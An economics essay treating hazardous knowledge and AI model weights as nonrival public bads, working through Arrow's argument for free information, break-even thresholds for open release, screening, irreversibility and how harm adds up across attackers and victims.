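# Hazardous Knowledge and AI Capabilities as Nonrival Public Bads

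## Nonrival goods, public bads and information hazards

Hazardous knowledge is true information that someone could use to do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the details of a flaw in software that thousands of companies run. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that can find such flaws by itself raises the same concern, although it is more a tool than a piece of knowledge. Economists have long classed useful knowledge, like street lighting, as nonrival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. Many of them, most famously Kenneth Arrow, have taken this as a reason to share existing knowledge freely. But knowledge is nonrival whether people intend to use it for good or for harm.

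### Four kinds of goods

A good is *nonrival* if one more person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Paul Samuelson brought the idea into modern economics in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who cannot both eat the same grain of rice but can both enjoy a Bruckner symphony without taking anything away from each other. Richard Musgrave added a separate test in 1959. A good is *excludable* if someone can keep particular people from using it. A landowner can fence a field, but a householder who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods.

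| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema |
| **Nonexcludable** | Common resource: fish in the open ocean | Public good: street lighting |

A *public good*, in the usual strict sense, is both nonrival and nonexcludable. However, CORE Econ's *Public goods and bads, open access, and shared resources* treats nonrivalry as the defining feature and uses "excludable public goods" for what others call club goods. Both properties also come in degrees. For example, a road is nonrival until traffic builds up.

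Rivalry and excludability differ in how far anyone can change them. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) describes rivalry as a purely technological attribute, whereas excludability depends on both technology and law. Radio was once a public good because stations could not stop people from tuning in, but digital technology has since made exclusion possible. A government may be able to restrict who gets hold of dangerous knowledge, but no law can change the fact that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

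### Public bads and externalities

A *public bad* is something harmful that falls on many people at once and that they cannot individually escape. Air pollution is the standard example. It is nonrival in that one resident's exposure does not reduce the neighbours' exposure, so the term here describes suffering a harm rather than using a good. CORE Econ explains that the equivalent of excludability is whether people can get protection. Polio was a public bad that became "excludable" in this sense once researchers had developed a vaccine.

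An *externality* is an effect of a transaction on someone who is not a party to it. Factory smoke that drifts over people who never bought the factory's products is a negative externality. A beekeeper's bees provide a positive one when they pollinate the orchard next door. Negative externalities matter most for dangerous knowledge. Here, *external harm* means the expected cost that a user's action imposes on others and that the user does not pay.

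External harm is not always a public bad. A burglar who empties one house harms that household but not the family across the street. Someone who starts an epidemic creates a public bad, because the harm extends to everyone within reach of the disease.

### Why growth economists prize nonrivalry

Romer's paper put nonrivalry at the centre of the theory of economic growth. Its most basic premise is that once somebody has borne the cost of working out instructions for working with raw materials, people can use the instructions repeatedly at no additional cost.

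Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it can make 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Suppose the firm had also doubled the design effort and produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling every input would then have tripled the storage it produced. Let A stand for the nonrival inputs (the design) and X for the rival ones (factories, workers, materials). Multiplying the rival inputs by λ multiplies output by λ, so F(A, λX) = λF(A, X). If a better design also raises output, then multiplying all inputs by λ > 1 multiplies output by more than λ, which economists call increasing returns to scale: F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

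Human skills, unlike designs, are tied to the people who have them. Romer's example is the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. A design remains after its designer dies, and anyone can copy it for a small fraction of the cost of creating it. Growth economists value ideas so highly because a society can accumulate them without limit and does not have to recreate them for each new user.

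The algebra holds whether or not the output F is welcome. Let A be a working method for breaking into some common type of computer system, and X the people, machines and hours that one break-in takes. A second group of intruders has to find its own X, but it can get A for the price of a copy, without paying for the first group's research.

### Knowledge and capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this sort of danger, *information hazard*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is broad, and Bostrom's typology ranges from blueprints for a thermonuclear weapon to the bare idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb. The typology catalogues possible harms, but Bostrom set aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with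 the benefits of information, which one would need to know before restricting anything.

Knowledge, in the sense of a finding or a recipe, has no effect until a competent person acts on it. A *capability* is the power to do a task, supplied by a document, a tool or an AI model, whether or not the user understands how it works. For example, someone who has read how a pin-tumbler lock works still has to practise before opening one, while someone with a good enough lock-opening machine needs neither practice nor an understanding of locks.

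Until recently such machines were mostly physical objects and therefore rival, but AI models are nonrival. The research group Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many", since a developer can train a model once and then run arbitrarily many copies of it, which nobody can do with a trained person. Romer's scheme counts the skill needed to carry out instructions as a rival input, in X. A model that does part of the work moves part of that skill into A. How much it moves is an empirical question, and the answer differs by task. Writing an intrusion program happens entirely on a computer, while growing a virus requires a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill.

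Growth economists have begun to notice these risks too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that production is like a chain with many weak links, so the large gains from AI will not come until machines can handle nearly all of them. The same structure may make the risks arrive sooner, because breaking a single link can do great damage. Jones's example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

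### Nonrivalry among attackers and among victims

Both the capability used in an attack and the harm it causes can be nonrival. Many attackers can use the same capability, and many victims can suffer the same harm. Either can happen without the other. Any number of thieves can use a published trick for emptying bank accounts, but each theft harms only one account holder. A chemical plant that only its owner can operate can pollute the air of a whole city. The worst case combines the two. If a method for making a contagious pathogen were widely available, each additional person who had it would be another possible source of an epidemic, and each epidemic could reach everybody.

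A stolen rifle arms one group at a time. If the thieves lend it to another gang, they go without it, and if the police seize it, they disarm whoever was holding it. The owner will probably notice that it is gone. A copied file arms everyone who has a copy at the same time. The original stays where it was, so its owner may never learn of the theft, and police who seize one laptop leave the copies on other machines untouched. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) calls this the "copy problem" and gives the example of a downloaded paper, which can be copied and reshared at almost no cost even if the original host takes it down.

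The comparison is limited because a rifle is ready to fire, while each holder of the file must still supply the rival inputs. If those inputs are scarce or expensive, a million copies may arm very few people.

### Model weights and the computers that run them

AI models separate unusually cleanly into a part that can be copied and a part that is scarce. Training produces a model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that turn its inputs into outputs, and these fit in a file. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, treats training as a fixed cost that produces nonrival weights, and running the AI model as a cost that recurs with every use. Epoch AI put the number of specialised chips commonly used to train a leading model in the tens of thousands, compared with a few dozen for each running copy.

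Chips are private goods. A chip can do only so many operations a second, so one user's computation displaces another's, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Sastry and colleagues rate computing hardware as highly excludable and trained models as only moderately so. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), a position paper that favors more sharing, likewise notes that even when weights are public, the chips and energy that make them useful are private.

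The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the cost of running a model could give substantial protection against misuse in some circumstances. Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if most progress came from longer computation, anyone who stole or downloaded the weights would still face a large bill for running them, and open models would do less to spread dangerous capabilities. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, since serving and modifying such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

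The computing cost Ord describes is highest for a thief who wants to run the model at the scale of a commercial service with many customers. An attacker may need to succeed only once. A modest company can afford a few dozen chips, and renting them is easier than buying them. Sastry and colleagues add that engineers can often compress a large model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, so that it runs on a wider range of hardware. The cost of computing power therefore limits how much each holder of the weights can do with them more than it limits how many people can hold them or who those people are.

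Excludability depends on what the developer does with the file. Under *controlled access*, people can use the model only through its developer, or the developer gives it only to chosen recipients. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that hosting a model lets the provider monitor use and withdraw access. The weights are still nonrival, so a hosted model is a club good, like the film in the half-empty cinema. *Open weights* are model parameters that anyone can download, copy and alter, and the developer cannot recall them. (People often call such models "open source", though most developers withhold the training code and data.) Open weights are a public good in the strict sense because they are nonrival and nonexcludable, however people later use them.

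Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Websites that host models can take one down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a real barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy that someone else has saved. Altered models spread as easily as the originals, so if one skilled person removes the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, thousands of unskilled people can download the result.

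This holds for defenders too. The hospital and the volunteer who maintains free software can download the same file as the extortionist, and they may be those least able to afford to develop or buy anything comparable. Commey observes that a release narrows the gap between rich and poor actors while raising the total capability in circulation, and that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. Nonrivalry alone therefore does not determine whether release does good or harm. The question is when society gains from letting everyone have something that costs almost nothing to share, given that some will use it to harm others.

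## Arrow's argument for free knowledge, and what external harm does to it

The classic economic case for sharing knowledge comes from Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Arrow asked whether competitive markets put the right amount of effort into invention and make good use of the results. He concluded that existing information should go to everyone who can use it, for no more than the cost of passing it on, and, separately, that a market economy will produce too little new information. Both conclusions change, in different ways, once some users harm other people.

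### What Arrow argued

In standard welfare economics, the price of a good should equal the cost of supplying one more unit. If the seller charges more, some people who value the good above that cost go without it, which benefits nobody. Another loaf of bread uses up flour and oven time, whereas sharing a discovery with another user adds only the cost of transmitting it. Arrow observed that this cost is often very low, and that if it were zero, "optimal allocation would obviously call for unlimited distribution".

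Suppose a new process would save 40 large factories $100,000 a year each and 60 small ones $20,000 each. If the inventor has to charge every factory the same annual royalty, $100,000 brings in $4 million and $20,000 brings in only $2 million. The inventor therefore charges $100,000, and the small factories keep using the old process. Society loses $1.2 million a year in savings, even though letting the small factories use the process would cost nothing.

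Yet the inventor may have developed the process to earn the royalty. Free distribution makes the best use of an invention, but it gives nobody a commercial motive to invent. Patents and trade secrets provide that motive, but to the extent that they succeed, people underuse the information. Arrow proposed funding research separately, through governments and other bodies that do not have to make a profit.

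Arrow also explained why information is so hard to own. Using it in production tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. A buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. These problems make it harder for inventors to get paid, but Arrow counted them as an advantage for distributing existing information, because leaks bring society closer to the free distribution it ought to have.

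### What "free" means

Arrow's rule is that the price of information should equal its marginal cost, so information should be free only when that cost is zero. He included this condition himself, writing that information should be free "apart from the cost of transmitting information".

The relevant cost is the *marginal social cost*, which is everything society gives up when one more person gets access. Arrow counted only the cost of transmission, which was reasonable for his examples, such as a cheaper production method or the discovery that some metal resists heat. He mentioned on his first page the literature on how private and social costs can diverge, but his argument about information deals only with benefits that the inventor fails to capture. One can add harm to that argument without changing the theory.

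Let b_i be what user i gains from access, h_i the expected external harm that user i causes, and c the cost of supplying one more user. Giving access to user i changes total welfare by b_i − h_i − c, so access is worth giving when

b_i > h_i + c.

If the user's work also benefits other people, as a vaccine researcher's does, b_i includes that benefit. Because information is nonrival, the supplier can apply the test to each person separately. Arrow's result is the special case in which h_i and c are both zero, so everyone who would gain anything from the information should have it.

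Suppose a method for finding software flaws costs nothing to copy. A hospital's security engineer would gain $5,000 from it and harm nobody. An extortionist would gain $50,000 and cause $2 million of expected damage. Of the two, only the engineer should have it, even though the extortionist values it ten times as much.

If suppliers could see each person's h_i, little of Arrow's conclusion would need to change. They would give the information to nearly everyone and refuse a few. They could also do this by charging each user c + h_i, which is zero for the engineer and $2 million for the extortionist. But attackers do not identify themselves, and some ways of distributing information do not let the supplier refuse anyone.

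### One decision for all users

Someone who publishes a document or a set of model weights cannot give engineers access while withholding it from extortionists, so the publisher has to apply the test to the whole population of users. Publishers of open weights also cannot count on built-in refusals to block harmful uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

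Suppose there are N potential users, and a fraction q of them, the malicious share, would use the capability to do harm. Each honest user gains b and harms nobody. For each malicious user, the capability raises the chance of completing an attack by d, the uplift, and a completed attack costs other people H. Copying is free. The total benefit is N(1 − q)b and the total expected harm is NqdH, so release pays when

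(1 − q)b > qdH.

In a hypothetical case, a million people use the capability, and each honest user gains $1,000. One user in 100,000 is malicious, which makes ten people. The capability raises each malicious user's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, and a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. The capability therefore adds an expected 0.1 successful attacks, or $1 billion in expected harm. This is slightly more than the $999.99 million gained by the other 999,990 users.

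N appears on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. Release to a thousand or a billion people with the same characteristics would be just as close to break-even. Nonrivalry increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so it does not by itself reverse Arrow's argument.

N does affect how much a mistake costs. If the malicious share were really two in 100,000, releasing to a thousand people would lose about $1 million in expectation, and releasing to a million would lose about $1 billion. It is therefore worth spending much more to learn the true figures before a wide release than before a narrow one.

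The cancellation also depends on each new group of users resembling the last. The first thousand readers of a technical paper may be specialists who gain a lot from it, while the millionth person to download a popular tool may gain little and be harder to vouch for. In that case b and q change as N grows, and the test has to be applied to the *next* group. The formula also assumes that every attacker adds the same amount to the total harm, which may not be true.

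Solving the inequality for q gives the break-even malicious share, the largest fraction of ill-intentioned users at which release still does no net harm:

q* = b / (b + dH).

The figures below are again illustrative, with b fixed at $1,000.

| Type of attack | Harm per attack (H) | Uplift (d) | Break-even malicious share (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against one household | $10,000 | 10% | 1 in 2 |
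| Extortion of a company | $10 million | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| Sabotage of a power grid | $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 100,001 |
| A pandemic | $10 trillion | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000,001 |

Arrow's conclusion holds for ordinary crime. In the first row, half of all users could be fraudsters before release did more harm than good. In the last row, the threshold is one malicious user in ten million, a share too small for any survey to measure. Anyone defending release in such a case has to argue about d instead. If the capability gives attackers no real help, d is zero, q* is 1, and free distribution is right however many users are malicious. The uplift also shrinks when attackers have a good substitute, which is one reason the best release policy in Commey's model depends on how quickly adversaries can find one.

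### Whether the attackers' own gains should count

The calculation above leaves out any gains to the attackers. An economist could object that this is arbitrary, because welfare economics usually adds up everyone's gains and losses without asking whether people deserve them. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, describes Arrow as a utilitarian who gave more weight to people's expressed preferences than moral philosophers tend to welcome. Taken literally, that approach would count an extortionist's preferences too.

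Let g be the attacker's gain from a completed attack. Counting it changes the condition for release to (1 − q)b > qd(H − g). The effect depends on the type of attack. A thief who empties a bank account gains about what the victim loses, so H − g is close to zero, and the only harms left are side effects such as fear and spending on security. By this accounting, publishing a method for stealing does almost no harm. Many people would reject the accounting for that reason, since a society that forbids theft has already decided not to weigh the thief's enjoyment of the money against the owner's.

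Counting attackers' gains hardly matters when private attackers cause disasters, because the destruction is far larger than anything they could gain from it. If the extortionists in the million-user example collect $10 million from an attack that does $10 billion of damage, counting their gain moves the break-even share from 1 in 100,001 to 1 in 99,901. Sabotage by governments is harder to assess. A state that disables a rival's power grid in wartime may value the result at billions of dollars, and whether release then looks good or bad depends on whose welfare one includes.

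### Why a single price does not sort users

The supplier could add a surcharge for the harm, much like a tax on pollution, and this would work if every user caused the same harm. In the example, the surcharge would be $1,000, which is the expected harm caused by the average user.

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out what to do when users cause different amounts of harm but all face the same price. His setting was congested facilities, such as busy roads. If each person's demand depends only on the price, the best surcharge is a weighted average of the harms,

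t* = Σ s_i h_i / Σ s_i,

where s_i is the amount by which user i's demand falls when the price rises slightly. People whose behaviour the price does not change get no weight, however much harm they do, because charging them more prevents none of it.

Attackers are likely to respond little to price. An extortionist whose chance of collecting a $10 million ransom rises by one percentage point would pay up to $100,000 for the capability, while the honest users in the example would pay $1,000 on average. Diamond's formula gives a surcharge of about $500 if attackers respond half as strongly to the price as honest users do, and zero if they do not respond at all, even though the average harm is $1,000 in both cases.

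Suppose the supplier in that last case adds a $1,000 surcharge, and honest users' valuations are spread evenly between zero and $2,000. Half of the honest users would leave, together losing about $250 million in benefits. All ten attackers would pay and stay, so the supplier would collect a good deal of money without preventing any attacks, and the malicious share of the remaining users would double.

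Charging a price can sometimes do more harm than good. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven 2012), a set of teaching notes on Diamond's paper, gives an example of two drivers who get in each other's way. One cares about the toll and the other cares about traffic. A toll keeps the first off the road, and the emptier road attracts the second. The best toll is zero, even though each driver harms the other. Something similar could happen in computer security. If a high price stops hospitals from using a tool that finds security flaws, they will repair fewer of them, and attackers who can afford the tool will have more to exploit.

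A price may still deter vandals and bored teenagers, who have little money and little at stake. Paying also tends to require a bank card or an account in somebody's name, and this identity check may deter more attackers than the price itself.

### Screening, and Arrow's advantage reversed

A supplier who controls access can check identities, watch for suspicious requests and cut people off. These safeguards depend on excludability, which Arrow saw as a source of waste. When every user is harmless, excluding anyone only loses benefits, but when some users are dangerous, exclusion can prevent enough harm to justify that loss. The leaks that Arrow counted as an advantage then spread the information to people who should not have it.

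Patents are the wrong kind of exclusion for preventing the misuse of dangerous knowledge. An inventor has to publish the invention to get a patent, which then stops only people who obey the law. A patent on a dangerous method would stop a small manufacturer from using it, but not a terrorist.

Real screening makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a screen stops a fraction a of the malicious users, wrongly shuts out a fraction r of the honest ones, and costs k for every applicant. It does better than open release when

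a·qdH > r(1 − q)b + k.

In the million-user example, expected harm and honest benefit are each about $1,000 per user. A screen that cost $50 per user, stopped half of the attackers and shut out a tenth of the honest users would prevent $500 of harm per user, at a cost of $150 in screening and lost benefit. Over a million users, it would save about $350 million compared with open release. If attacks did a tenth as much damage, the same screen would prevent only $50 of harm per user and still cost $150, so open release would be better.

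These numbers compare two imperfect arrangements. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised Arrow's paper at length for instead judging real markets against an ideal that no institution could reach. He called this the "nirvana approach" in a passage reproduced in *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), and according to Essential Scholars (2023) most economists now know it as the nirvana fallacy.

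The criticism applies to both sides of the argument about dangerous information. Those who favour publication should not assume that every defender will read the paper and act on it, and those who favour restriction should not assume that the screen never leaks or that the official who runs it can tell a student from a saboteur. If a restricted file leaks after a month, the screen has prevented a month of harm, but honest users who obey the restriction may go without the file for much longer.

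### When nobody can undo the release

Under the test so far, release is a choice made once, with fixed odds. But people learn more about a capability over time, and the supplier can act on what they learn only if the choice is still open. Arrow also studied this problem, in a 1974 paper with Anthony Fisher on the development of wild land, where bulldozing a forest today rules out keeping it tomorrow.

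Dasgupta gives a simple version of their model, which also applies to releasing a capability. A developer can release now or wait a year. Releasing now brings a net benefit of B₀ during the first year. By the end of that year, everyone will know whether the capability is dangerous. With probability p it is dangerous, and its circulation from then on is worth B_x < 0. Otherwise it is benign, and its circulation is worth B_y > 0. The interest rate is r.

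If the developer could withdraw the capability, the only question now would be whether B₀ is above zero, because a bad surprise would simply lead to withdrawal. If withdrawal is impossible, release now also commits society to B_x in the bad case. Release now then beats waiting only when

B₀ > −pB_x / (1 + r).

Because B_x is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so the capability has to pass a stricter test. Economists call the difference the *option value* of waiting. It does not depend on risk aversion.

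Suppose releasing a capability now would bring $100 million of benefit in the first year. There is a 10% chance that the capability is dangerous and does $2 billion of net harm after the first year, and a 90% chance that it is benign and brings $1 billion of benefit. The interest rate is 5%. Releasing now has an expected value of about $767 million, so a developer who only checked whether expected benefits exceed expected harms would go ahead. But waiting a year, and then releasing only if the capability proves benign, is worth about $857 million. Releasing now would be better only if the first year's benefit were above about $190 million.

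Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, sectors can switch at different times from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. In the model, it is best for a few sectors to switch early and for the rest to follow gradually, as time passes without a disaster and people become more confident that none is coming.

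Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. They assume that the damage from misuse grows with the technology's power, so rapid improvement makes an irreversible mistake more harmful. The benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come.

Both models assume that time alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous. If people can find out only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, and it is better to try it on a scale they can still reverse. Controlled access can allow this for an AI model, because the developer collects some of the first-year benefit and can still withdraw the model. That option is worth less if someone else is about to release an equivalent.

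### When markets invest too much in invention

Arrow also claimed that a market economy invests too little in research. He gave three reasons: research is risky and nobody can fully insure against failure, inventors capture only part of the value of what they find, and charging for information reduces its use. One of his examples is the discovery that a certain metal resists heat. In principle, everyone who used the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer, as should a second inventor who was inspired to test related metals and anyone who benefited from those results. No patent system could track all these uses. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results are mostly inputs to other research.

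He backed this up with a small model of an invention that cuts the cost of making a product. If the cost falls from $10 to $8 and a competitive industry sells a million units, the inventor can charge a royalty of up to $2 a unit and collect $2 million. The price stays at $10, so the inventor captures the whole benefit. If the invention cuts the cost much further, the most profitable royalty may leave the new price below $10, and consumers then keep some of the gain. In both cases the inventor receives no more than the invention is worth to society, and the prediction of underinvestment depends on this limit.

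An inventor's private return can exceed the return to society when the invention causes harm that the inventor does not pay for. Write P for the private return, S for the benefits to others that the inventor does not capture, and E for the unpaid harm to others. The return to society is P + S − E. Leaving risk aside, the inventor does too little research when S is larger than E and too much when E is larger than S. In Arrow's analysis E is zero, so the only possible bias is toward too little research.

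Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that private returns to information can be too high even when nobody suffers physical harm. In his example, everyone in a community owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. One person secretly learns that the weather will be good, sells the bad-weather claims that they now know are worthless, buys more good-weather claims, and ends up with 333 units. If everyone had learned this at once, prices would have adjusted and each person would have kept 200. The information is very valuable to its owner but has no value to the community because it doesn't increase the harvest.

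Hirshleifer applied this to inventors as well. Eli Whitney spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, mostly without success, but he could have speculated on cotton, land and shipping before others understood what the machine would do. Hirshleifer concluded that there is no reason to presume that markets underinvest in research, though he did not claim that they always overinvest. Later work on patent races, which Dasgupta summarises, likewise found that the threat of competition can push an established firm to spend more on research than is best for society.

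For harmful inventions, Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, set out the comparison formally. A firm decides how much to spend on research without knowing what it will find. If it succeeds, it gets a product that earns a profit of π. With probability 1 − β the product is beneficial and society gains w_g, which is more than π. With probability β it is harmful and society loses w_b. An unregulated firm sells the product either way, so its research effort is proportional to π. An ideal planner would shelve the harmful products, so the right amount of effort is proportional to (1 − β)w_g. The firm does too much research when

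π > (1 − β)w_g.

If a beneficial product is worth twice as much to society as to the firm, the firm overinvests when the chance of harm is above one half and underinvests, as Arrow argued, when it is below.

The size of the harm, w_b, does not appear in this condition because the planner can always keep a harmful product off the market. That may not be possible with dangerous knowledge. Suppose that whatever the firm discovers will leak and be used. The expected value of a discovery to society is then (1 − β)w_g − βw_b, and the firm does too much research whenever its profit, π, is greater than that. If the harm from a bad discovery is ten times the firm's profit, overinvestment begins when the chance of harm is above one in twelve, instead of one in two. So when discoveries can't be contained, there is reason to be more careful about which research to fund, as well as what to publish.

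One remedy is to make inventors pay for the harm, and Immordino and colleagues find that such penalties work well if they can be as large as necessary. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If fines cannot exceed the firm's profit, they no longer deter the most harmful products, which in the model are also the most profitable. When harm is likely enough, requiring proof of safety before sale is better for society. Any such rule also discourages some research that would have led to good products, because firms do not know beforehand whether what they find will be harmful. The best policies in the model mostly leave research below the ideal level.

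Intellectual property law does little to correct the imbalance. The law review article *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* argues that patents let inventors collect a share of the benefits they create for others but largely shield them from the harms. *Antisocial Innovation* proposes that patent and antitrust law stop presuming that all innovation is socially valuable.

Recent models of the AI industry differ on whether companies invest too much or too little in capability, depending largely on what the models include. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) leaves out harm to third parties. In its model, an AI company overinvests in capability only if the profit it takes from rivals exceeds the benefit it creates for customers but isn't paid for. The direct effect is toward too little investment, much as Arrow would have expected.

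*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) also considers harm to outsiders. A business that gives an AI agent access to many of its systems bears only part of the loss if an intruder takes the agent over, because some of the damage falls on customers, partners and critical infrastructure. Such a business never deploys less AI than would be best for society, and may deploy more. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology can adopt it too fast and in the wrong sectors first. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax generally cannot correct the order of adoption, so it may be better to temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

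*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes conditions under which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off, and constructs a case in which they would gain from more capacity. These results are all theoretical and don't establish how large S and E are for any actual AI system. E is especially hard to measure because harms can be diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms have these features.

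The market can also underinvest in some research while overinvesting in other research. A company that develops better ways to detect new diseases helps many people who will never pay it, so S is large and the market will probably fund too little of this work. E is large for a company that sells tools for breaking into phones, because it can charge its customers a high price while the phones' owners suffer the harm, and the market will probably fund too much of that work. A general subsidy for research would increase funding for both.

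## How harm adds up across attackers, victims and releasers

The test for open release multiplied the number of attackers by the uplift and by the damage from one attack. That works for some harms but not others. A hundred fraudsters may do a hundred times as much damage as one, or less if they compete for the same victims. If a hundred people try to start a pandemic, only one has to succeed. Dangerous secrets are similar, since any one of the people who hold a secret can release it.

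### Adding up the damage to victims

To decide whether to bake another loaf of bread, a baker compares its cost with what one buyer would pay. That comparison doesn't work for a streetlight, because everyone on the street benefits from the same lamp. Samuelson's rule is to add up what all of them would pay and compare the total with the cost of the lamp. *Lectures on Public Finance* (2015) derives the rule for public goods in general:

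Σ MRS_i = MC,

where MRS_i is how much private consumption person i would give up for one more unit of the good, and MC is the cost of producing that unit.

The total harm from a public bad is the sum of the harm to each victim. Let D_j be what one more unit of harm costs victim j, and C the cost of preventing that unit. Prevention is worth paying for as long as Σ D_j is greater than C.

Suppose better air filters at a virus laboratory would cost $30 million a year and slightly reduce the chance that a virus escapes. Fifty million people live within reach of an outbreak, and each values the extra safety at $1 a year. The filters are worth buying because their total benefit is $50 million a year. But no resident would pay for them alone, and each might hope that the others will.

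The damage figure H in the test for release already adds up the harm to all victims. A pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage costs about eight billion people an average of $1,250 each, an amount that a burglar can easily cost one household.

### Harm that runs out and harm that does not

In a 1975 textbook on environmental policy, William Baumol and Wallace Oates divided externalities into two classes. An externality is *undepletable* if one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's, as with smoke over a city. It is *depletable* if it does, as with garbage, because a truckload dumped on one lawn cannot also be dumped on another.

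Baumol and Oates wondered whether depletable harms really occur. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, offered acid deposition as an example. Every pound of sulfur that a factory emits has to land somewhere, so if more falls on one farm, less falls on the others. Let a_j be the share that lands on person j, with all the shares adding up to one, and let D_j now be the damage from each ton that person j receives. The factory should cut its emissions until the cost of removing another ton equals

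Σ a_j D_j.

If each of a thousand households loses $100 for every ton of pollution it receives, another ton of sulfur does $100 of damage in total, because the ton is split among the households. But a ton of smoke that affects every household in full does $100,000 of damage.

Baumol and Oates also argued that whoever causes either class of harm should pay a tax equal to the damage, but that only victims of a depletable harm should receive compensation. Freeman replied that compensation should depend on whether victims can choose, at no cost, how much of the harm they receive, not on whether the harm is depletable. A landowner who can accept or refuse loads of garbage needs a price per load in order to accept the right number. A farmer under a sulfur cloud has no such choice. Paying the farmer may still be fair, but it does not make the outcome more efficient because it does not change where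 the sulfur lands.

Like the farmer, most victims of an attack can protect themselves, but only at a cost, as Freeman's householders do when they install air filters or spread lime on their gardens. Freeman counts these costs as part of the damage. Repaying victims in full could do harm, because a company that expected it would have less reason to keep backups.

Any number of attackers can use a dangerous method once it is public, but the harm they do with it may still be depletable. Suppose a published trick works on 100 bank accounts, each holding $10,000, and everyone who learns it tries to empty one account chosen at random. Ten thieves would steal about $96,000 on average, slightly less than $100,000 because some thieves may pick the same account. A hundred thieves would steal about $634,000. A thousand could steal at most the $1 million in the accounts, so each would get less than $1,000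 on average.

Peskin (1988), in *One More Externality Article*, pointed out that neither of the two classes covers this sort of crowding. Each visitor to a crowded beach uses up some of the space that the others came for, so everyone both causes the problem and suffers from it, and there is no fixed quantity of harm to divide among them. Peskin proposed using "depletable" for cases in which people use up something valuable, such as a beach or a road. Thieves use up the supply of easy targets, and this crowding reduces the harm that each additional thief does to the public.

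That limit resets each month, because bank accounts fill up again on payday. Theft also creates fear, which is undepletable, so every account holder may pay for extra security, including the many who are never robbed.

The harm from a pandemic has no comparable limit until the virus has reached nearly everyone. Infecting one person does not use up the virus, and it makes the people around them more likely to catch it.

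### Counting attackers

Suppose k attackers work independently, and each has a probability p of succeeding. On average, kp of them will succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 100% minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, the two measures soon diverge.

| Attackers (k) | Expected successes (kp) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
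| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

With 100 attackers, the average number of successes is one, but sometimes two or three succeed and often none do.

The damage from repeatable harms, such as extortion, depends on the expected number of successful attacks. As long as there are plenty of targets, damage grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so stopping half of them halves the damage, whether there were ten or a thousand.

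*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates cybersecurity risk by multiplying the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It first estimates the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how much AI with a given level of skill would change each factor, and a computer simulation combines their answers, including their uncertainty. Several small changes can together produce a large one. If AI raised all four factors by 20%, the total risk would slightly more than double.

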